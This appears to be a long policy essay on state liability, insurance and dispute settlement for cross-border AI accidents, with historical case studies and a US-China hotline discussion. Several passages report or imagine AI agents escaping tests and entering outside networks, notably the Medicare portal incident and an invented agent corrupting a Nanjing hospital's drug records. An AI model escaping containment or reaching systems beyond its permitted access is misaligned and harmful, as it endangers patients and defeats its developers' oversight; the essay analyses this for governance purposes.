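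The case for holding the developer's state liable weakens once copies of a model spread. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Theft raises a harder problem. In 2017 the WannaCry malware disabled 200,000 computers in more than 150 countries, using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked. The evidence pointed to North Korea, but *International Cybertorts* (Crootof, 2018) cites a report that Chinese experts and social media users mostly blamed the United States. A treaty that made the developer's state liable for stolen models would in effect adopt their view. It would give that state a strong reason to make its laboratories guard their models, but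 it would be unfair if the thief's state paid nothing.

One solution is to let the injured state claim full compensation from the developer's state, which could then recover a share from the other states responsible, as joint launching states can. A framework by Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, could help to set those shares. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, it traces responsibility through five sets of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. For altered models, negotiators could borrow from the EU's new product rules, which, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, treat an outside developer who substantially modifies software without authorisation as a manufacturer. Under a similar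 treaty rule, the state of whoever removed a model's safeguards would be liable first.

A narrower treaty could avoid most of these problems by covering only the tests and training runs that developers carry out themselves. It would have covered the Medicare entry and most of the other known incidents of 2026, but it would not cover accidents by customers or by people running downloaded copies.

### What counts as damage

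The space treaty's definition of damage covers only injury and property, so it would exclude most of what the agents did in 2026. Crootof would make states pay for "significant" cross-border harm done through computers, even if they had broken no rule. She asks whether "significant" means a thousand dollars, a million or ten million, whether the victim's wealth should matter, and whether interference in an election should count. She would let states develop the answers by choosing which injuries to contest. That might work for customary law, but a treaty that left the threshold open would invite a dispute over every claim.

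If negotiators set a monetary threshold, it should apply to the total loss from an incident, not to each victim's loss. Suppose one faulty agent costs 10,000 small firms $50,000 each. The total loss is $500 million, yet no firm would reach a threshold of $1 million.

Trout's scheme covers much larger events, which he calls "Critical AI Occurrences". They include events that cause catastrophic losses and events that easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). Near misses are worth including because catastrophes are rare and near misses may be the best available evidence of how one could happen. But a near miss may leave nobody to compensate, so a treaty would need to attach other consequences, such as a duty to report it and open the records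 to investigators.

Tran also considers slow harms, such as biased decisions and the erosion of local cultures. The nuclear treaties deal with delayed illness by allowing more time to bring claims. The Paris Convention generally allows ten years for property claims, and its 2004 revision allows thirty for personal injury. More time would not help much with slow AI harms, because it may be impossible to tell which of many systems caused them. Negotiators would do better to leave these harms out of the treaty and list the costs that an intrusion reliably causes, such as investigation, restoration of data, lost services and reasonable steps to limit the damage.

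### Absolute liability or fault

Crootof would apply strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, to intentional harm and to extremely hazardous activities. She sees arguments for a more lenient standard where the activity is socially useful and the harm unintended. For those cases she cites Beatrice Walton, who would ask whether the state had used due diligence. Walton developed the idea of state liability for minor cyber attacks in *Duties Owed*. A treaty with a due diligence standard would add little to the no-harm rule beyond making it certain that the rule covers software.

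Li gives the fullest argument against absolute liability. Absolute liability suited the early space age, he writes, because governments controlled their missions directly, reaped all the benefits and held all the information about accidents. He argues that companies now run many missions, AI systems make decisions that nobody can fully predict, and information is easier to obtain. He would focus instead on whether anyone had adequately overseen the AI's development and testing. But Ioana Bratu and colleagues, whom Li cites, see no particular difficulty in holding a state absolutely liable for damage on the ground, however autonomous the spacecraft.

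Li's point about information does not hold for AI laboratories. Australia learned of the Medicare entry only when OpenAI reported it. An injured state that had to prove poor oversight would need documents it could not see. Unpredictability does not clearly favour the developer either. A company that cannot predict what its agent will do still decides whether to connect it to the internet, and a hospital the agent reaches has no say in that decision.

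The stronger objection is Tran's warning that strict liability might slow down useful work if developers have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented. But strict liability would also give developers a reason to ask whether a risky test is worth running at all, whereas a fault standard does so only if a court would call the test careless.

Defences could soften the rule. Trout would keep only two, which apply when victims failed to limit their losses or wrongfully caused the accident. Oren Gross, another scholar Crootof discusses, would make an injured state bear part of the loss if its own cyber security was poor. This would give governments a reason to fix old systems. But most networks have some known weakness, so the developer's state could raise this defence in almost every case. The defence should therefore probably cover only gross neglect.

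Negotiators could also set two standards of liability, as the space treaty does for damage on the ground and collisions in orbit. Bystanders, like the hospital, would not have to prove fault, but businesses that chose to use the agent would.

### Why a company may refuse a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose a company has $50 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its AI will cause $500 billion in harm. A safeguard costing $0.2 billion a year would halve the risk. The yearly saving is the fall in probability, 1 in 2,000, multiplied by the loss. For society, that is $0.25 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its $50 billion, so it would save only $0.025 billion a year and wouldn't buy the safeguard.

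Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court orders. If a treaty made the company's state liable for the $450 billion the company could not pay, the safeguard would save the state an expected $225 million a year. That is more than the safeguard costs, so the state would have reason to require it.

| Who bears the loss | Loss borne | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $0.2 billion a year? |
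|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | $50 billion | $0.025 billion | No |
| Company and insurers, with liability capped at $200 billion | $200 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| State, for everything the company cannot pay | $450 billion | $0.225 billion | Yes |
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $0.25 billion | Yes |

A government might require the safeguard without a treaty, to protect its own people. But if $300 billion of the harm would fall abroad and the government counted only losses at home, it would see a saving of $0.1 billion and would also decline. The treaty changes the result by making the government count foreign losses too.

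Governments often fail to plan for rare events, although the example assumes that they do. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 0.4 percent chance of happening during a four-year term, so a government may hope that the bill falls to a successor. A treaty could instead require each state to pay a yearly contribution based on the risk its companies pose. In this example, the fair charge for the $450 billion would be $0.45 billion a year, falling to $0.225 billion once the state required the safeguard, a saving that ministers would see in the next budget.

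### Caps and insurance

Trout wants to cap the developer's liability, which he argues bankruptcy already does. He says a legal cap well above the company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance up to that cap, would make more money available than unlimited liability without insurance. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to make them do less. In the example, however, the company and its insurers would buy the safeguard only if their combined liability reached $400 billion, so whether $200 billion is enough depends on what the next useful safeguard costs.

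Trout suspects that the leading developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Insurance would also correct this bias, because a premium turns a remote loss they might ignore into a bill they have to pay now. Insurers also carry out inspections. In the American nuclear industry, they send specialist engineers to the plants, and utilities that insure one another through a mutual company must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The institute once brought about the removal of senior executives at a utility by showing the board and the federal regulator the warnings they had ignored.

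So far, the insurance market can cover only a small part of a catastrophe. The reinsurer Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Large AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

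Insurers are concerned about many linked AI losses as well as large single ones. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI losses could pile up across different kinds of policy. Many insurers are withdrawing coverage instead of raising prices. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

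That leaves governments to cover the top layer. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a programme like the American nuclear scheme of 1957, in which private insurers paid first and the federal government covered further losses. Tran objects that vaccines protect the public, whereas AI companies mostly pursue profit, so taxpayers could cover the losses while shareholders kept the gains. Public money is easier to justify where a government runs the system or sponsors its development. Charging the companies for the guarantee would answer much of Tran's objection.

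Tran points out that a high compulsory minimum, like the Paris Convention's, could exclude poorer countries from an AI treaty because their companies and insurers could not meet it. The Vienna Convention lets each state set its own level, and the two nuclear systems ran separately until the late 1980s, so victims in a Vienna country did not necessarily have a claim after an accident in a Paris country. An AI treaty could avoid this split by setting a high minimum for the few companies that build the most capable models and a low one for everyone else.

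### Who investigates and who decides

An injured state has little reason to trust an investigation run by the origin state alone, but investigating for itself would give it access to a rival's most valuable technology. Crootof proposes an independent international institution with its own experts and investigators, partly so that injured states don't have to act on their own. For most claims, its staff would need the company's logs but not the model itself, so a treaty could let them examine the logs on the company's premises and report only their conclusions.

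Companies would also have to keep those logs. If a company failed to do so, the treaty could presume that its agent caused the damage, provided other evidence pointed to that company. Sometimes nobody will be able to identify the culprit. Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts, in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, examine whether an injured state could then hold the state whose networks carried the attack responsible in the culprit's place. They worry that this would lead to more countermeasures, some against the wrong government. Crootof replies that the danger is smaller if the state held responsible owes only compensation, because countermeasures against a state that has committed no wrong are unlawful. That state may still resent paying for someone else's agent, so it would be better for a shared fund to pay in such cases.

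A permanent tribunal with binding powers would suit injured states better than the space treaty's largely advisory commission, but Crootof observes that states want clearer rules for cyberspace without strict enforcement. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* proposes using national courts, by rethinking the immunity that normally protects foreign states from suits there. This would help victims whose own government does not bring a claim, but the courts of rival states would probably not respect each other's judgments.

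Routine claims may not need a judge. A fund's staff could pay a hospital's restoration costs according to a fixed schedule, as the vaccine schemes paid patients, and leave only the largest or most disputed claims to a tribunal.

### Why the leading states might not sign

The United States and China have the most to lose from such a treaty, since their companies build the most capable models and would cause many of the accidents. Tran expects their rivalry to encourage each to let foreigners bear the risk and to suspect the other of hiding information. The US government already resents much milder rules. Sowetan's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) reports that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news have angered the Trump administration, which called a later plan for user safety "censorship".

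Both countries could also be victims, since a foreign AI agent could enter the systems of their hospitals, banks and power grids. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted liability for satellites although they could expect to be the ones paying claims. But satellites seldom hit anything, so they could expect to pay little. AI agents had reached dozens of organisations within months, and a government that expects frequent claims will want a high threshold for liability or a low cap on compensation.

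Other countries could start without them. Johanna Weaver, formerly Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the UN, told Sowetan that Australia's record of regulating technology despite American resistance would let it lead a campaign for stronger AI safeguards. A group of such countries could require every AI company that sells to their citizens or builds data centres on their land to carry insurance and accept claims, including over tests it runs at home. The requirement would have to apply to the company rather than its products, because the model that entered the Medicare portal was never for sale. This would secure some money for victims, but it would not bind the US government to supervise anyone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* finds existing AI agreements too narrow, too exclusive or impossible to enforce, and such a group would have the same weakness.

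### Whether liability encourages concealment

Absolute liability removes a company's motive to hide carelessness, because it must pay for every accident regardless of fault, but the company still has a reason to hide the accident itself. Suppose it owes the hospital $30 million but has an even chance of escaping detection if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet then costs it $15 million on average, half as much as reporting the accident.

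A treaty could reverse the calculation by making it more expensive to hide an accident than to report it. If a company that hid an accident had to pay three times the damage, hiding it would cost $45 million on average, compared with $30 million for reporting it. Removing the liability cap for companies that hide accidents would have a similar effect in a large case. Governments also need an incentive to disclose, because a state that is liable for its companies may help them hide accidents. The treaty could start the injured state's time limit for claims only when that state learns of the accident, and reduce the compensation owed by a state that gives prompt warning.

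A treaty should treat near misses more gently, since outsiders would seldom discover them on their own. The American nuclear institute collects lessons and shares them among its members, and it rarely took a utility's failings to the regulator. An AI treaty could likewise bar claimants from using reports of near misses, though a company should lose this protection if it then ignores the problem.

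### When money cannot repair the harm

Compensation is of little use if an accident kills millions of people or destroys the institutions that would have to pay. Bloomberg Law concedes that insurance may become largely irrelevant to harm "on a civilizational scale". The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't deter anyone who expects that no court would survive to hear the case.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes making developers pay before an accident happens, by requiring them to buy an indemnity from the government at fees that reflect the risk they pose. The money could never compensate the victims of an extinction, but a developer would pay less as soon as it made its system safer. The yearly contributions described above could work the same way between states.

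The difficulty is estimating the risk. If the chance of disaster in the example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the safeguard would save society only $25 million a year and would not be worth its cost. Nobody has the accident record to tell those two cases apart. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that the US government ask insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism. This would improve estimates of how much a disaster might cost, but it would help less in estimating how likely one is.

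In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) sees an important role for insurers but does not present insurance as a full substitute for regulation. He discloses that he has since joined a company that insures AI. Liability can make companies and governments more careful about accidents that someone could survive and pay for. For the worst accidents, a treaty would need to directly limit what laboratories may build or run and let inspectors stop a test before it starts.

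## Whether claims have settled accidents between rival states

Until a liability treaty for AI exists, two rival governments would have to settle an accident by the older means of inquiry, negotiation and payment. In theory, a claim can prevent escalation because it gives an angry government an alternative to retaliation and gives the other government a sum that would end the dispute. Seven cases offer a rough test. In six, a state's own forces did the damage, and the seventh concerns the Chinese authorities' conduct in a pandemic. The cases are therefore evidence of how rivals settle, but only indirect evidence about private technology, where the company's government can say it had nothing to do with the accident.

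### The Dogger Bank inquiry

On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died, several more were wounded, and one boat sank. The Russians also hit their own ships. Britain was Japan's ally, the press was furious, and British cruisers shadowed the Russian fleet down the coast of Spain.

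The danger of war passed within about a week, long before anyone had established the facts. Russia expressed regret, promised compensation, left several officers behind as witnesses and agreed to an international inquiry. The Hague Convention of 1899 had provided for commissions of inquiry only to find facts, but the two governments also asked this one to assign blame. Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard the evidence in Paris.

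The admirals reported on 26 February 1905. Most of them concluded that there had been no torpedo boats and that the Russian admiral had no justification for opening fire. They added that this did not discredit his military qualities or his humanity, which the Russian government could quote at home. Russia paid about £65,000. Two years later Britain and Russia settled their rivalry in Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet, though more because of their shared worry about Germany than because of the admirals' work.

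This is the best case for the theory. The promise of an inquiry meant that neither government had to act for four months. But Russia was already losing one war and was in a poor position to fight another, and France, Russia's ally and Britain's friend, was pressing both to settle. Both governments wanted to avoid war, and the inquiry gave them a respectable way to do so.

### The Lucky Dragon, a case between allies

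On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Fallout reached the Japanese tuna boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Japanese inspectors also found contaminated fish from other boats, and the price of tuna collapsed.

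On 4 January 1955 the United States agreed to pay Japan $2 million *ex gratia*, "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japan accepted the money as full settlement of all claims arising from the 1954 tests and decided for itself how to divide it between the crew and the fishing industry.

The two governments took ten months to settle, although they were allies and nobody doubted whose bomb it was. The settlement ended the official dispute and protected the alliance but did little to calm the public. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and the first world conference against them met in Hiroshima that August.

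### Iran Air 655

The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. President Ronald Reagan expressed regret, and within days his government offered to pay the families without admitting liability. It maintained that the crew had acted in self-defence.

Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, relying mainly on civil aviation treaties. The United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction. The two governments settled on 9 February 1996, before the judges had ruled on the objection or the merits. The United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. The same agreement included another $70 million for unrelated financial claims. The United States again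 expressed deep regret and admitted no legal responsibility.

Relations did not improve after the settlement. The United States had banned almost all trade with Iran in 1995, and in August 1996, six months after the settlement, Congress passed new sanctions on foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil. The lawsuit also cannot explain why the two sides stopped fighting in the Gulf, because Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the shooting and did not sue until the following year. The suit kept the claim open and gave the lawyers a forum, which is probably why the families received anything from a government that had no diplomatic relations with their own.

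### Korean Air Lines 007

The Soviet Union never paid for a similar act. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow first said the plane had flown on. After five days it admitted that its forces had stopped the flight, but insisted the plane had been on an American spying mission. When the United States presented claims on behalf of its own citizens and of South Korea, which had no relations with Moscow, Soviet diplomats refused to accept the notes.

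Soviet divers found the flight recorders in the autumn of 1983, but their government kept this secret until the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, disclosed it in 1992. In 1993 investigators from the UN's civil aviation agency concluded from the recordings that the crew had probably left the autopilot in the wrong mode and never noticed. Paying compensation in 1983 would have undermined the Soviet government's claim that the aircraft was a spy plane, and handing over the recorders would have discredited that claim entirely.

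The families sued the airline in American courts, where it was liable under a treaty on air travel. This is one of the few cases in which private suits produced compensation after claims between states had failed. The lack of a settlement between the states did not lead to war. Reagan called the shooting a massacre but kept arms control talks going, and in 1984 states agreed to amend the main aviation treaty to state expressly that they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A failed claim can leave relations bitter without causing escalation, and relations may not improve even when a claim succeeds.

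### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty other people. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government broke off military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. President Bill Clinton apologised publicly within days.

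In June an American envoy explained in Beijing that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had marked the wrong location on its maps. The Chinese government called this unconvincing and has never accepted it. Yet on 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. On 16 December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, if Congress approved, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American buildings. The United States treated its payments as voluntary. The following April, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

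The two governments settled the matter without a court or outside inquiry. Both had much to gain, because China wanted to join the World Trade Organization. They signed a trade agreement on 15 November, a month before the second payment deal, and military contacts resumed early in 2000. Although the governments never agreed on why the bombs had fallen, they did agree on who had dropped them and on the value of the damage.

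### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

The most recent settlement came about in a similar way, but more slowly. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny, in southern Russia. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's aviation agency first suggested a bird strike, according to The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down*. On 28 December President Vladimir Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say what role air defence had played.

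Aliyev wanted Russia to admit responsibility, punish the people involved and pay compensation. In October 2025 Putin told him that two missiles aimed at Ukrainian drones had exploded about ten metres from the plane, and promised both compensation and punishment. According to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*, Russia pointed out around the same time that a Russian insurer had already paid the airline 1.003 billion roubles and the victims and families 358.4 million. Azerbaijan replied that the insurance payout was not compensation from the Russian state. In December Russian investigators closed the criminal case without holding anyone to account.

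The Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement on 15 April 2026, almost sixteen months after the crash. Their joint statement, printed in Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026), attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace and mentions compensation. OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash* notes that the statement does not say whose system it was, how much Russia will pay, to whom or when. Kazakhstan had still not finished its investigation. In June, Russian deputy foreign minister Mikhail Galuzin said the two countries had resolved everything connected with the crash, according to Azernews' *Azerbaijan, Russia resolve all issues related to AZAL plane crash, official says* (2026).

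Azerbaijan dropped the demand for punishment. An unnamed expert told JAMnews that it did so because Iran had come through its conflict with the United States and Israel less weakened than Azerbaijan had hoped, and quarrelling with Tehran and Moscow at once looked too risky. If so, the terms depended at least as much on the balance of power as on the merits of the claim.

### Missouri against China

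A claim can also make things worse. In April 2020 the American state of Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and several Chinese public bodies over COVID-19. The courts held that sovereign immunity, the rule that protects foreign states from most lawsuits, barred nearly all of the case. They allowed one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because they classed hoarding as a commercial activity. The Chinese defendants did not appear, so on 7 March 2025 the court entered a default judgment for more than $24 billion, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* reports. The figure was an expert's estimate of over $8 billion in lost tax revenue up to 2051, tripled under competition law. Mississippi won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion that November.

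Neither state is likely to collect. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains that the states can seize only property that the defendants themselves own and used for the hoarding, and it is hard to imagine what property would qualify. The Missouri Attorney General's Office has nevertheless promised to go after Chinese-owned assets, including farmland.

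The Wuhan city government and two Chinese scientific institutions have sued Missouri and several of its current and former attorneys general for defamation. A Wuhan court began hearing the case in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). The plaintiffs want 356.4 billion yuan (about $53.5 billion) and public apologies in outlets such as the New York Times and CNN, according to The News International's *Chinese court hears $53.5 billion COVID defamation suit*. Hubei province has hired an American law firm to fight the Missouri judgment, according to Wong's *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling* (2026).

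If Missouri seized protected Chinese property, China could respond in kind. Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* notes that Chinese law lets courts reduce a foreign state's immunity if that state's courts have reduced China's. The United States is responsible under international law for Missouri's actions, so American government property in China could be at risk, and an unlawful seizure might also justify countermeasures. The law professor Chimène Keitner called the litigation political theatre with "no clear off-ramp for either side to save face". The two national governments did not negotiate any of these claims, and neither court heard both sides before the American judgment.

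| Case | Deaths | Time to settlement | Payment | What the acting state accepted | Relations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | 2 that night | 4 months to the report | About £65,000 | Regret; an inquiry blamed its admiral | Better within three years |
| *Lucky Dragon*, 1954 | 1 | 10 months | $2 million | No legal liability | Alliance held; public anger lasted |
| KAL 007, 1983 | 269 | None | None from the state | The shooting, but no wrong | Hostile, without armed conflict |
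| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | 7 years 7 months | $61.8 million | Regret, no legal liability | Still hostile |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | 3 | 7 months | $32.5 million, and $2.87 million from China | An apology for a mistake | Largely repaired in a year |
| Azerbaijan Airlines, 2024 | 38 | Almost 16 months | Not public | An unintended strike, in vague terms | Officially repaired |
| Missouri and COVID-19 | Not the basis of the award | None | $24 billion awarded, none collected | Nothing | Countersuit |

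### What the statistics add

Famous cases are a biased sample, since historians remember crises that nearly became wars. Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by counting disputes systematically. Most of this research concerns borders, rivers and maritime zones, which have long records.

In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), Todd Allee and Paul Huth compared governments' decisions to negotiate with their decisions to seek a binding ruling, using attempts to settle territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. Leaders were more likely to choose a ruling when they faced strong domestic opposition and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public. Allee and Huth call the benefit "political cover", because a president who gives up an island after losing a case can blame the judges instead of having to defend a choice to concede it. The study does not measure whether courts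 prevent violence.

In *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication* (2010), Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon used data from the Issue Correlates of War project on states' competing claims to territory, rivers and maritime areas. They found that binding methods ended these claims more often than direct talks or non-binding help such as mediation. In *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Paul Hensel used the same project's data for the Americas and Western Europe since 1816. They found that states complied better with their agreements when an international institution had been actively involved, particularly through a binding decision.

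These results may overstate the effect of courts, because a state has to consent to a binding ruling and can keep back the disputes it is unwilling to risk losing. Suppose there are 100 disputes, of which 20 are easy and have a 90 percent chance of ending by any method, while 80 are hard and have a 25 percent chance. If governments send ten of the easy disputes to court, nine will end. Negotiators get the other ten easy disputes and all the hard ones, and will end 29 of 90. The success rate is then 90 percent for courts and 32 percent for negotiation, even though each dispute was equally likely to end by either method.

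George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties may only mean that states promise what they would have done anyway. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as the value of the territory or the balance of military power, but not for a government's private view of what losses it can tolerate.

The bias may partly run the other way, since governments often go to court after years of failed talks, and the leaders in Allee and Huth's study did so where concessions were unpopular. So the studies give some reason to believe that a ruling helps a willing government carry out an unpopular deal. They offer much less evidence about a sudden accident between two nuclear powers, because the dangerous period after an intrusion may last a week, while a border dispute can wait a decade for judges. China, like the United States, does not accept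 the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. When the Philippines took China to arbitration over the South China Sea, China refused to take part and in 2016 rejected the award.

### What the settlements have in common

In the five settled cases, the parties needed to agree on who had acted and on some common description of the event as unintended, but not on everything that happened. China rejected the American explanation of the Belgrade bombing, and the Russian and Azerbaijani statement omits the owner of the missile. In the Korean case, Moscow admitted the act after five days but said it was justified, so the parties could not agree to describe it as unintended.

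None of the paying governments admitted breaking the law, with the partial exception of Russia, which paid in 1905 after an international panel blamed its admiral. The 1872 *Alabama* award also shows that a great power can pay after an adverse ruling, but Britain had agreed to the arbitration and its rules beforehand. Besides protecting a government's pride, refusing to admit liability avoids setting a precedent for the next accident. The Soviet Union likewise paid Canada for Cosmos 954 without admitting liability.

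Payment usually came as a lump sum, which let each side describe it differently. The United States paid a fixed rate for each victim of Iran Air 655, but as part of a larger financial package. In the settlement over the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, China also paid the United States, so China could receive far more money while the United States could say that both had paid for damage.

Leaders also had to defend the deal at home. This was easiest when something larger was at stake, such as a trade agreement or a common enemy. Without such an interest, settlement took more than seven years in Iran's case and almost fifty for Britain's judgment against Albania over the Corfu Channel. Claimants dropped the demand for punishment more often than any other. Russia did not punish its admiral for the attack on the trawlers, the captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal, and Azerbaijan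 settled although nobody had been convicted.

Because the cases are few, these conditions are better treated as a checklist than as causes. Governments may find formulas whenever they want peace, and the formulas themselves may matter little. The Dogger Bank inquiry is the strongest evidence against this, because agreeing to it visibly changed what both fleets did next.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

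The United States and China have begun work on the earliest stage of such a crisis, when one side has to tell the other what is happening. Kahn's *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and agreed to discuss a hotline for AI incidents that affect national security. Later that week, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

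The two governments published slightly different texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House version refers to a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably just branding, but officials on both sides would need to know whether an ordinary hacking tool counts.

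In mid-November that was still unclear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports Bessent as saying that month that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

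Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of the reported outcomes deals with investigating an accident or paying for it.

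The military talks have advanced a little further. US and Chinese officers and officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, Beijing suspended an existing hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to revive it in November 2023 but used it little. Because either side can suspend such a channel in protest, it may be unavailable when an accident happens.

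*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) and other accounts describe a CNN report of a near miss earlier in 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had reportedly used a language model to prepare an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were ready to board when officials checked the underlying material and called off the operation. Had they boarded, the United States would have been answerable for its own forces, as it was in Belgrade, and the old methods of settlement would have applied fairly directly. An accident caused by a private laboratory would be harder to handle at first, though perhaps easier later.

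### An invented accident in Nanjing

Suppose that early in 2027 an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent gets out through a badly configured server, enters the network of a large public hospital in Nanjing and corrupts its drug records. Two patients die after receiving wrong doses. The hospital closes for two weeks and loses $30 million, and the company has still not noticed that the agent got out.

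In the first days after discovery, the hospital's technicians see a skilled intruder working from rented servers in a third country. Chinese investigators would naturally suspect an American intelligence agency. Hugging Face also suspected a deliberate attack at first, even though it had no government secrets to protect, and the climate between these two governments is much worse. AP reported that in September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that Beijing called the accusation unfounded. In December, hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into US agencies.

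China's security ministry has shown that it can treat a runaway agent as a company's failure, as it did over the German wiki, but nobody died in that case and the site was not Chinese. The first risk to the process is that Chinese officials retaliate within a week of the accident, for example by disrupting an American hospital network. The dispute would then be about deliberate state conduct on both sides, and compensation for the original accident probably couldn't settle it.

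In the first week, China calls on the new channel to ask whether the United States is responsible. The American official checks with the intelligence agencies and truthfully answers that the government knows of no such operation. Two months later the company finds the agent's records, and the first answer now looks like a lie in Beijing.

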